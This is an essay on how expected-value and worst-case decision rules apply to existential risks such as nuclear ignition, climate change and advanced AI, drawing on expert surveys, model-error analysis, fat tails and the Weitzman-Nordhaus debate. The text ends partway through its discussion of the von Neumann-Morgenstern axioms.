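# Expected Outcomes and Worst Cases in Decisions about Existential Risk

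## Setting out the decision: averages, typical outcomes and worst cases

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity, or that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and governments, companies and philanthropists already make decisions that raise or lower the chance of each. They can use two broad approaches from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. One ranks options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The other gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, and its extreme form ranks options by their worst outcomes alone. When extinction is a possible outcome, the two approaches can lead to opposite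 choices.

The definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the idea into use in *Existential Risks* (2002), counted any threat that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples in which people survive, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world for ever. Greaves adds that extinction counts only if it is premature, since physics guarantees that humanity will end eventually. People at the time may also be unable to tell whether an event qualifies, because a world dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse early. If the definition depends on the value actually lost, even helping someone across the road would count as an existential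 catastrophe if it led, through unforeseeable events, to such a dictatorship a century later. To avoid results like this, Greaves considers defining the catastrophe by the loss of expected value instead.

### The great downside dilemma

Many existential threats come with something people want. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) describes civilisation's choice about whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it works out but could destroy civilisation if it does not. Baum begins with Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to pull the trigger for a million dollars, but someone who is broke and chronically ill could reasonably reconsider if the money might pay for a cure. The decision depends on the prize, the number of bullets and what life is like without the gamble.

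The American team that tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 faced a choice of this kind. Some of its physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small, and the test went ahead, but a report on the question, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable".

Baum considers stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles drop out within five or ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly and harm a population already in trouble. Baum thinks it plausible that civilisation could endure ordinary global warming but collapse under this sudden kind, and suggests that abstaining may then be best, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption.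 But if the loss of civilisation has a finite value, an expected-value calculation will always allow some probability of interruption low enough to make the risk worth running. Abstaining however unlikely the interruption fits better with a rule that is based only on the worst case.

Baum considers a gamble on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across a wide range of domains. Suppose that launching an AGI brought a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population with no decline in quality of life. The expected population would then equal the present one. If the chance of success were 51 per cent instead, the expected population would be 2 per cent larger than the present one, and anyone who ranked gambles by expected population would have to launch. Baum asks whether humanity really prefers that gamble, and whether the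 answer would change if humanity had a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else without AGI, but leaves both questions open.

The last question has become one of the main grounds for criticising the roulette comparison. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient has no safe option, and is in nearly the same position as Baum's sick gambler. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits. Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people now alive, a restriction that Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, describes as very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The restriction matters a great deal because the value of each outcome depends on whose lives are counted.

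### Options, states and utilities

Decision theorists write a choice of this kind as a table. The rows are the options. The columns are the states of the world, meaning the conditions that matter to the result but lie outside the chooser's control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat, which may or may not be seaworthy. Life on a sound boat has a value of 200, life on an unsound one 20, and staying at home 100 either way. If the two states are equally likely, the boat comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100. In general, for an option A with outcomes O₁ to Oₘ in states S₁ to Sₘ:

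EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(Oₘ)

Here p is a probability and u is a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, used in place of money, years or lives. EU stands for expected utility, which is expected value calculated with utilities. Someone who cared only about the worst case would stay at home, since a worst case of 100 is better than one of 20.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), treats the probabilities as the degree of confidence a reasonable observer should have given the current evidence, so they need not be observed frequencies. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty. By the same standard, the first atomic test carried an existential risk, although physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

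The spacing between utilities, and not only their order, can change which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which option comes out ahead. Setting the utility of extinction at 0 therefore only fixes the point from which other outcomes are measured, and does not imply that extinction is neutral.

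### Three ways to summarise an uncertain prospect

In everyday planning, "the average" often means the result that a planner would get under average conditions, which is a different number from the average of the results. Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, illustrates the confusion with a statistician who drowns while wading across a river that is three feet deep on average. In 1997 the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks planned for that figure. The river rose above 50 feet and breached the dikes, and the flood forced 50,000 people from their homes. Because the dikes would have held at 49 feet but failed slightly above 50, the damage at the average height was far below the average damage over all the heights that the river might have reached. *Mindle 4*, a chapter from one of Savage's books, gives another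 example, in which a drunk wanders along a busy highway. He is alive at his average position, the centre line, but his average outcome is death.

Expected value avoids this mistake because it is calculated by valuing every outcome first and then taking the mean. The median is the middle outcome when outcomes are ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability. It is a reasonable proxy for the typical outcome, but it can stay the same while the tail, the extreme outcomes at the end of a probability distribution, gets much worse. The worst case is the least valuable outcome that an option could have, whatever its probability.

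In 1994, officials in Orange County, California, relied on a single expected path of interest rates. According to Savage, considering the full range of paths would have shown a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion or more, which is what then happened. Savage criticises the officials for leaving this risk out of their calculation. The loss itself does not prove that the investments had a poor expected value, because an investment with a good expected value can still carry a 5 per cent chance of a large loss.

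### The three-option example

Suppose a government controls a powerful new technology and can deploy it now, delay it for testing, or forgo it for good. The technology may be harmless, have a danger that testing would find and fix, or have a danger that no testing would fix. Which of these is true is settled before the government chooses, so the three possibilities can serve as states. Each outcome has a value from 0, for extinction, to 100, for the best outcome.

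| Option | Unfixable danger (4%) | Danger that testing would fix (6%) | No danger (90%) | Expected value | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Delay and test | 0 | 92 | 92 | 88.3 | 92 | 0 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.90 × 100 = 90, delaying has 0.96 × 92 = 88.3, and forgoing the technology has 40. A government that follows expected value deploys. A government that follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, forgoes the technology, because 40 is better than 0. Neither government delays, although delay cuts the probability of extinction from 10 to 4 per cent and lowers the value of the good outcome by 8 points. Rules between these two extremes can favour delay, and some people favour it in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI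 researcher who wrote an essay with five others calling for a slower race to superintelligence, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

The same figures can be expressed as losses relative to the best outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the expected loss from an event as its probability times the average loss if it happens, and adds that losses from anything outside the event must be included separately. Deploying now has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10. Delay has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4 from extinction and 0.96 × 8 = 7.7 from waiting, for a total of 11.7. Delay reduces the expected loss from extinction by 6 points, but the 8 points lost in the other 96% of cases outweigh that reduction.

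Deploying now comes out ahead only narrowly. If the chance of the fixable danger were 8 per cent instead of 6, with the chance of no danger correspondingly lower, the expected value of deploying now would fall to 88 and delay would be better. Delay would also be better if its success were worth 94 instead of 92, even though the outcomes would keep the same ranking. The median barely responds to the danger. If the chance of the fixable danger rose to 36 per cent, deploying now would still have a median of 100, but its expected value would drop to 60. Planning for the typical outcome would then mean deploying a technology with a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone.

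The example's biggest simplification is in the row for forgoing the technology, where the value of 40 is certain only if a world without the technology faces no existential risk. The 40 is also a judgement about value, representing a future much poorer than the best one but still well clear of disaster. Someone who thinks that giving up the technology would leave humanity permanently stunted, which Bostrom classed as a kind of existential catastrophe in a 2013 paper, would enter a number closer to 0. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that it is rational to rely on a simplified table like this one to the extent that you have good reason to think a complete table would give the same answer. When the values being compared are as close as 90 and 88.3, few real decision-makers could be confident of that.

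### Three disputes that get run together

People may object to deploying the technology in the example for different reasons. Some think the percentages are wrong. Anyone who puts the fixable danger at 15 per cent will calculate an expected value of 81 for deploying and 88.3 for delay, and will choose delay because its expected value is higher. People also disagreed about the probability of disaster in the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, and the difference clearly mattered even without a theory of caution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) reports that managers at the US space agency NASA said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

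Price's principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This follows from expected value, though it is easy to mistake for an argument against it. If one loss is a million times larger than another, it matters equally at a millionth of the probability. Ignoring a small chance of extinction is an error whether we judge by expected value or by the worst case.

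People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether the tail deserves weight beyond its probability. One person may deploy the technology while another forgoes it. Further testing or argument about the probabilities would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about how to choose given the same prospects.

Sometimes there are no percentages to agree on. Thoma distinguishes risk, where the chooser knows the objective probabilities, from uncertainty, where the chooser can only judge them subjectively. In harder cases, the chooser can assign probabilities to only some states, or to none. Both are cases of ambiguity in the broad sense, which economists also call Knightian or deep uncertainty. Without the 4, 6 and 90 per cent, the expected values in the table can't be calculated, but the worst cases can still be identified. This gives worst-case rules a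 practical advantage when the odds are unknown, but it doesn't support overweighting the worst case when the odds are known.

Existential threats make all of this harder, first because there is no recovery. Bostrom's 2002 paper separates endurable disasters, after which people can rebuild or adapt, from terminal ones. A terminal disaster also removes everything that later generations could have done. A defender of expected value will say that the utility assigned to extinction should include this loss, which is one more reason to set it very far below the utility of other outcomes. A critic may reply that a loss that rules out every later choice calls for a different decision rule, not just a lower utility.

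The choice is also made only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one traditional defence of maximising expected value, which is that it works well as a strategy over the long run. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can expect to end up near the average. A government that deploys the technology in the example gets either 100 or 0, never the average of 90, and after a 0 it has no later chance to make up the difference.

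Finally, new technologies have hardly any track record. By contrast, humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred, and smaller impacts help scientists estimate how often larger ones occur. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by seeing what went wrong and correcting it, but this cannot work for an accident that kills everyone. For a technology that no one has yet deployed, the 4, 6 and 90 per cent would have to come from somebody's judgement.

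## Estimating the tail: model error, expert disagreement and fat tails

Humanity has never gone extinct, so no one can estimate the probability of extinction by counting past cases. People have to calculate it from a theory, ask experts, or extrapolate from smaller disasters. All three methods are least reliable in the tail, where an error too small to notice elsewhere can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

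### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The laws of probability then give

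P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument has a flaw, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would therefore make almost no difference.

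A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill. An argument can fail in its theory, in its calculations, or in its model, which is the simplified picture of the particular case that scientists build from the theory. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete, as physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

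A possible flaw could lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The correction matters much less for large risks. With the same two chances of one in a thousand, the 10 per cent chance of extinction from deploying now in the three-option example would barely change.

Another worry is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper and conclude that even someone 90 per cent sure that their method is wrong should raise the probability from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

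The weakest point is the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, because it often largely determines the overall estimate and nobody knows how to estimate it. This became a practical problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole. Physicists published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, and no one can be that sure of an argument. Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from the risk society might accept. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the second term of the formula, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance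 of a flaw in the safety case is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

The history of such safety cases gives some support to both sides. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays cause violent collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were, so survival alone proves little. By then, an American collider had been running for five years with a safety case that relied on the incomplete argument. After correcting for the omission, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger.

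Independent arguments reduce the problem. The main analysis of black holes at the Geneva collider argued that they would evaporate, and that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, which a black hole must do to be dangerous. If both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would still consume the Earth too slowly to matter. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed.

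### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced this problem before anyone had written down the formula. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller reportedly calculated that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air, and he told Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The reaction would spread if fusing nitrogen nuclei released heat faster than the hot air lost it.

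Three of the project's scientists set out the answer in the 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They calculated that the air would radiate away more energy than the reactions would produce at every temperature. The ratio of energy lost to energy produced shrank as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6, but reaching such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then planned. Even then, they wrote, fast electrons would pass their energy to light, which would drain further heat from the burning region.

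If this argument was sound, ignition was impossible and the first term of the formula was zero, so all the remaining risk lay in the second term. Nobody recorded a probability for that term. With the figures from the earlier example, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and a one in a thousand chance of ignition given a flaw, the risk of ignition would be one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss would be 2,300 lives, before counting any later generations. The scientists themselves asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and both are reasons to suspect a flaw.

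Nuclear physicists made this kind of mistake eight years later. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that models can fail even in a hard science, among experts who know that the stakes are high. The atmosphere was never in danger, but the physicists of 1945 relied on the same sort of model that failed in 1954.

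### Combining experts who disagree

For many threats no one has a calculation to correct, so a decision-maker has to ask experts for estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 10.4 per cent. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the cube root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. It gives about 1.6 per cent.

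The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, and the geometric mean can depend heavily on the lowest. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10.3 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.16 per cent. One overconfident optimist can therefore bring the geometric mean close to zero, while one alarmist can keep the arithmetic mean high whatever the other experts think.

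*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for someone who has no idea which expert to trust. If one of the three is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. It has the same form as the model-error formula, with one term for each way the world might be. The arithmetic mean suits cases where experts work from incompatible theories, such as when one thinks a disaster is physically impossible and another thinks it is likely.

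The case for the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence better. Suppose all three experts learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The arithmetic mean is 16.1 per cent if they update before averaging, but 18.8 per cent if they average before updating. The geometric mean is 3.2 per cent in either order. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related proof that, except in trivial cases, arithmetic averaging cannot match the conclusion of someone who treats the experts' opinions as evidence and updates on them. The geometric mean therefore looks better when the experts have each weighed the same theories and differ because they have seen different evidence.

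Neither condition fits existential risk very well. Experts on these threats often disagree about the basic theory, and they also read each other's work. *Opinion Pooling* also surveys a third approach, which uses imprecise probabilities and so need not produce a single number. This avoids false precision, but the decision-maker then needs a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown.

### What the panels have estimated

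From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the largest organised attempt to settle such disagreements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading others.

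| Group | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

These medians come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of six on extinction, but only by a factor of about two on catastrophe. The organisers had hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

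The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050. A major harm event is a lower bar than extinction, so the result does not show that the two groups' views have moved closer since 2022. The wording of such questions can matter a good deal. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after a critic showed that it had misdescribed a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgements.

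Combining experts' answers remains a practical problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is over three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

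In the three-option example, that gap would change the decision. Suppose the total danger of deploying now were 5 per cent, with the same proportions of fixable and unfixable danger as before. Deploying would have an expected value of 95 and delaying 90.2. If the total were 16.2 per cent, the expected values would be 83.8 for deploying and 86.0 for delaying. Two governments that read the same survey and maximised expected value could choose differently if one used the median and the other the mean.

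Estimates also depend on who answers. When people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a similar question beforehand, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. They were probably more worried than most people, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly. Close agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the 2023 question from 241 AI models built by 33 developers. The median was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from those surveys.

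Surveys about policy don't directly measure how large respondents think the danger is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could hold that view because they think the danger is large, or because they are strongly averse to a danger they think is small.

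### Fat tails

Experts also look to smaller disasters for guidance. How useful these are for estimating the largest ones depends on how fast probability falls as size increases. Adult heights have a thin tail. They roughly follow a bell curve, in which about 1 in 700 of the people more than two standard deviations above average are also more than four above it, and only about 1 in 50 billion of those are more than eight above it. In a fat tail, probability falls much more slowly, so extreme events can dominate the average.

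The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which economists first used to describe wealth. If the smallest event has size m, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(size > x) = (m / x)^α

where α is the tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. Each doubling of size multiplies the probability by the same factor, 2^(−α), however far out the tail one has already gone. That factor is 12.5 per cent when the index is 3, and 47 per cent when it is 1.1.

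In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the largest fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. When α is 3, the top 1 per cent of events account for about 5 per cent of the mean, so ignoring them would still give roughly the right average. When α is 1.1, they account for about 66 per cent. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

This makes experience a poor guide. A record of 100 independent events has a 37 per cent chance of containing none from the top 1 per cent. With a tail index of 1.1, the average of a record without any of these events would typically be about a third of the true mean or less. That estimate would look stable until the first very large event occurred.

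Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a test for whether the tail matters to a decision. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. They then repeat the analysis with earthquakes that come once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it changes a good deal but eventually settles, the tail matters, but they can still find a best policy. If the distance goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, there is no best policy, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

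Deaths alone cannot make an expectation undefined, since a disaster can kill no more people than there are. But the loss of utility may have no such limit, a possibility that led to a long dispute among climate economists. Expectations can also be undefined for other reasons when a calculation includes the far future.

### The dismal theorem, step by step

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme warming could overwhelm everything else in an economic analysis. Using 22 published studies and a rough allowance for gases from thawing soils, he guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but the argument he built on them, the dismal theorem, does not depend on their exact values.

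Weitzman's argument begins with how much present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Weitzman uses a standard utility function in which the value of an extra unit is C^(−η), where η, the curvature, measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. If η is 2, a value he considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1 per cent of today's level. The amount people would give up now is the expected value of C^(−η), adjusted for how much they discount the future.

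Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that large negative values of Y mean economic collapse. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, very bad values are so improbable that the expected value is finite. Economists had used formulas of this kind in thousands of papers.

In reality, people don't know the spread and must infer it from a limited number of observations. They must average over all the bell curves consistent with the evidence, including some very wide ones. This gives a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. Far from the center, its density falls in proportion to |Y|^(−(n + k)), where n is the number of observations and k represents prior knowledge about the spread.

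The last step is to compare how fast the probability falls with how fast the value rises. Suppose n + k is 20. In the far tail, doubling the size of Y divides the density by about a million, but it also squares the value of an extra unit. When C goes from one ten-thousandth of today's level to one hundred-millionth, that value rises from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶, which is 100 million times more. The next doubling divides the density by another million or so and raises the value to 10³². The product of density and value keeps growing, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the density fall faster, but for any finite number of them, the value eventually rises faster than the density falls.

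No one could live on one hundred-millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman sets a floor under consumption at a level that represents the end of civilisation. He does not claim that people would really pay an infinite amount. The floor depends on a parameter, λ, which is modelled on the value of a statistical life and measures how much consumption society would give up for a lower chance of its own destruction. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption, or about 1 per cent when λ is 100 and 0.1 per cent when λ is 1,000. By the theorem, the expected value grows without limit as λ does, whatever the amount of data.

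The floor makes the answer finite but leaves it very sensitive to λ. Weitzman calculates that with λ at 1,000, society would give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. With λ at 100, the figure is 33 per cent. Weitzman thinks λ can be estimated to within about a factor of ten at best.

Weitzman's argument uses ordinary expected-utility theory. He gives the worst outcomes no more weight than their probability, yet the result can be nearly as cautious as a rule based only on the worst case.

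### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and developed his objections in the 2010 paper. His simplest objection concerns the utility function. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however improbable the collision, even at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus considers this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

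Nordhaus also shows that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong. If the probability density of very low consumption falls in proportion to C^k as C approaches zero, the expected value is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for declines of more than 15 per cent, and about 2.4 for those of more than 70 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Taking k as 3, Nordhaus concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

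That conclusion may be too optimistic. Nordhaus estimates the index from the cumulative distribution, as in the Pareto formula above, so the expected value becomes infinite once η reaches the index. That makes the threshold 3 instead of 4, and only about 2.4 for the most severe declines, not far above Weitzman's 2. The data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world stayed intact and could trade with them or send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a collapse with no outside world left.

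In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that real people would not pay infinite amounts, but denies that this removes the problem. Economists can make the infinity a large finite number by capping the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the size of that number depends on where they put the cap or the cut, and they have little evidence to guide them. Nordhaus had also suggested that society could wait, learn how bad warming would be and then change course. Weitzman answers that society might learn too late, because about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years, and about 20 per cent after 1,000.

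Weitzman then imagines a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model. He argues that policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, much as a homeowner who hears conflicting advice about fire insurance should not flip a coin. His argument works if the policymaker pools the models by arithmetic mean, since the average of a fat tail and a thin one is still fat. A geometric pool of a bell curve and Student's t would have a thin tail, and the infinity would disappear. The choice of pooling method changed a risk from 10.4 to 1.6 per cent among three experts, and here it determines whether the theorem applies.

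### Which assumptions carry the result

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms by the assumption they attack, and finds that only those aimed at the utility function succeed. Some critics had noted that Weitzman's infinite value applies to the first tiny unit of consumption transferred to the future, and that people might still set a finite limit on the total they would give up. Millner agrees if the transfer is certain, but no climate policy can guarantee consumption in every future. If a policy only shifts the probabilities, that total can be infinite too. Using the damage function from Nordhaus's own model and a common distribution for long-run warming, Millner finds that this happens when η is above 1.5.

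The fat tail is easier to dispute. It depends on how people describe their ignorance before they see any data, and Millner notes that another respectable method gives a thin tail. Warming by any given date may also have an upper limit, because the oceans take so long to heat. But Millner doubts that this is enough to save the standard analysis, because the usual damage functions leave some consumption at any temperature, even one that would boil blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of getting that hot, the expectation is infinite for every η of 1 or more, even if the tail is thin.

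The result therefore depends on the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Millner instead uses a utility function with a finite value at zero consumption, and the infinities vanish even with a fat tail. A parameter in this function, ν, controls how bad ruin is. Between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, the amount that people would give up for one certain unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million. Above ν = 1, this amount hardly changes. So Weitzman was wrong that every cap leaves an enormous and arbitrary number, but anyone who uses this function still has to justify their choice of ν.

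Nordhaus's asteroid example does not settle that choice, even though most people may be unwilling to pay much to avoid a remote disaster. Millner shows that a society can have unlimited aversion to a shared catastrophe even if every member's aversion is limited. This can happen when a few members are extremely risk-averse and the society's utility function adds up everyone's preferences. Whether those few people should have so much influence is an ethical question. Millner adds that the debate had left out another ethical question: how to value a change in the number of people alive.

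The three-option example gives extinction a value of 0, so the worst outcome has a finite value, but the best option still depends on what that value is. If extinction were worth −100 and the other values stayed the same, deploying now would have an expected value of 80 and delay 84.3, so delay would be best. If extinction were worth −2,000, the expected values would be −110 for deploying now, 8.3 for delay and 40 for forgoing the technology. A government that maximised expected value would then forgo the technology, as maximin recommends, even though the probabilities were unchanged.

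## Choosing by expected value: the case for it and the problem of ruin

In the three-option example, a government that follows expected value deploys the technology because the average outcome is 90, even though the actual outcome will be either 100 or 0. The best-known argument for doing so does not depend on anyone receiving the average. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

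### The four axioms

The four conditions, or axioms, are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Someone with complete preferences either prefers one of any two gambles or finds them equally good. Someone with transitive preferences who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that when A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that if A is better than B, a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is.

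Completeness and transitivity alone would allow almost any ranking. Continuity and independence do most of the work, and maximin breaks both.

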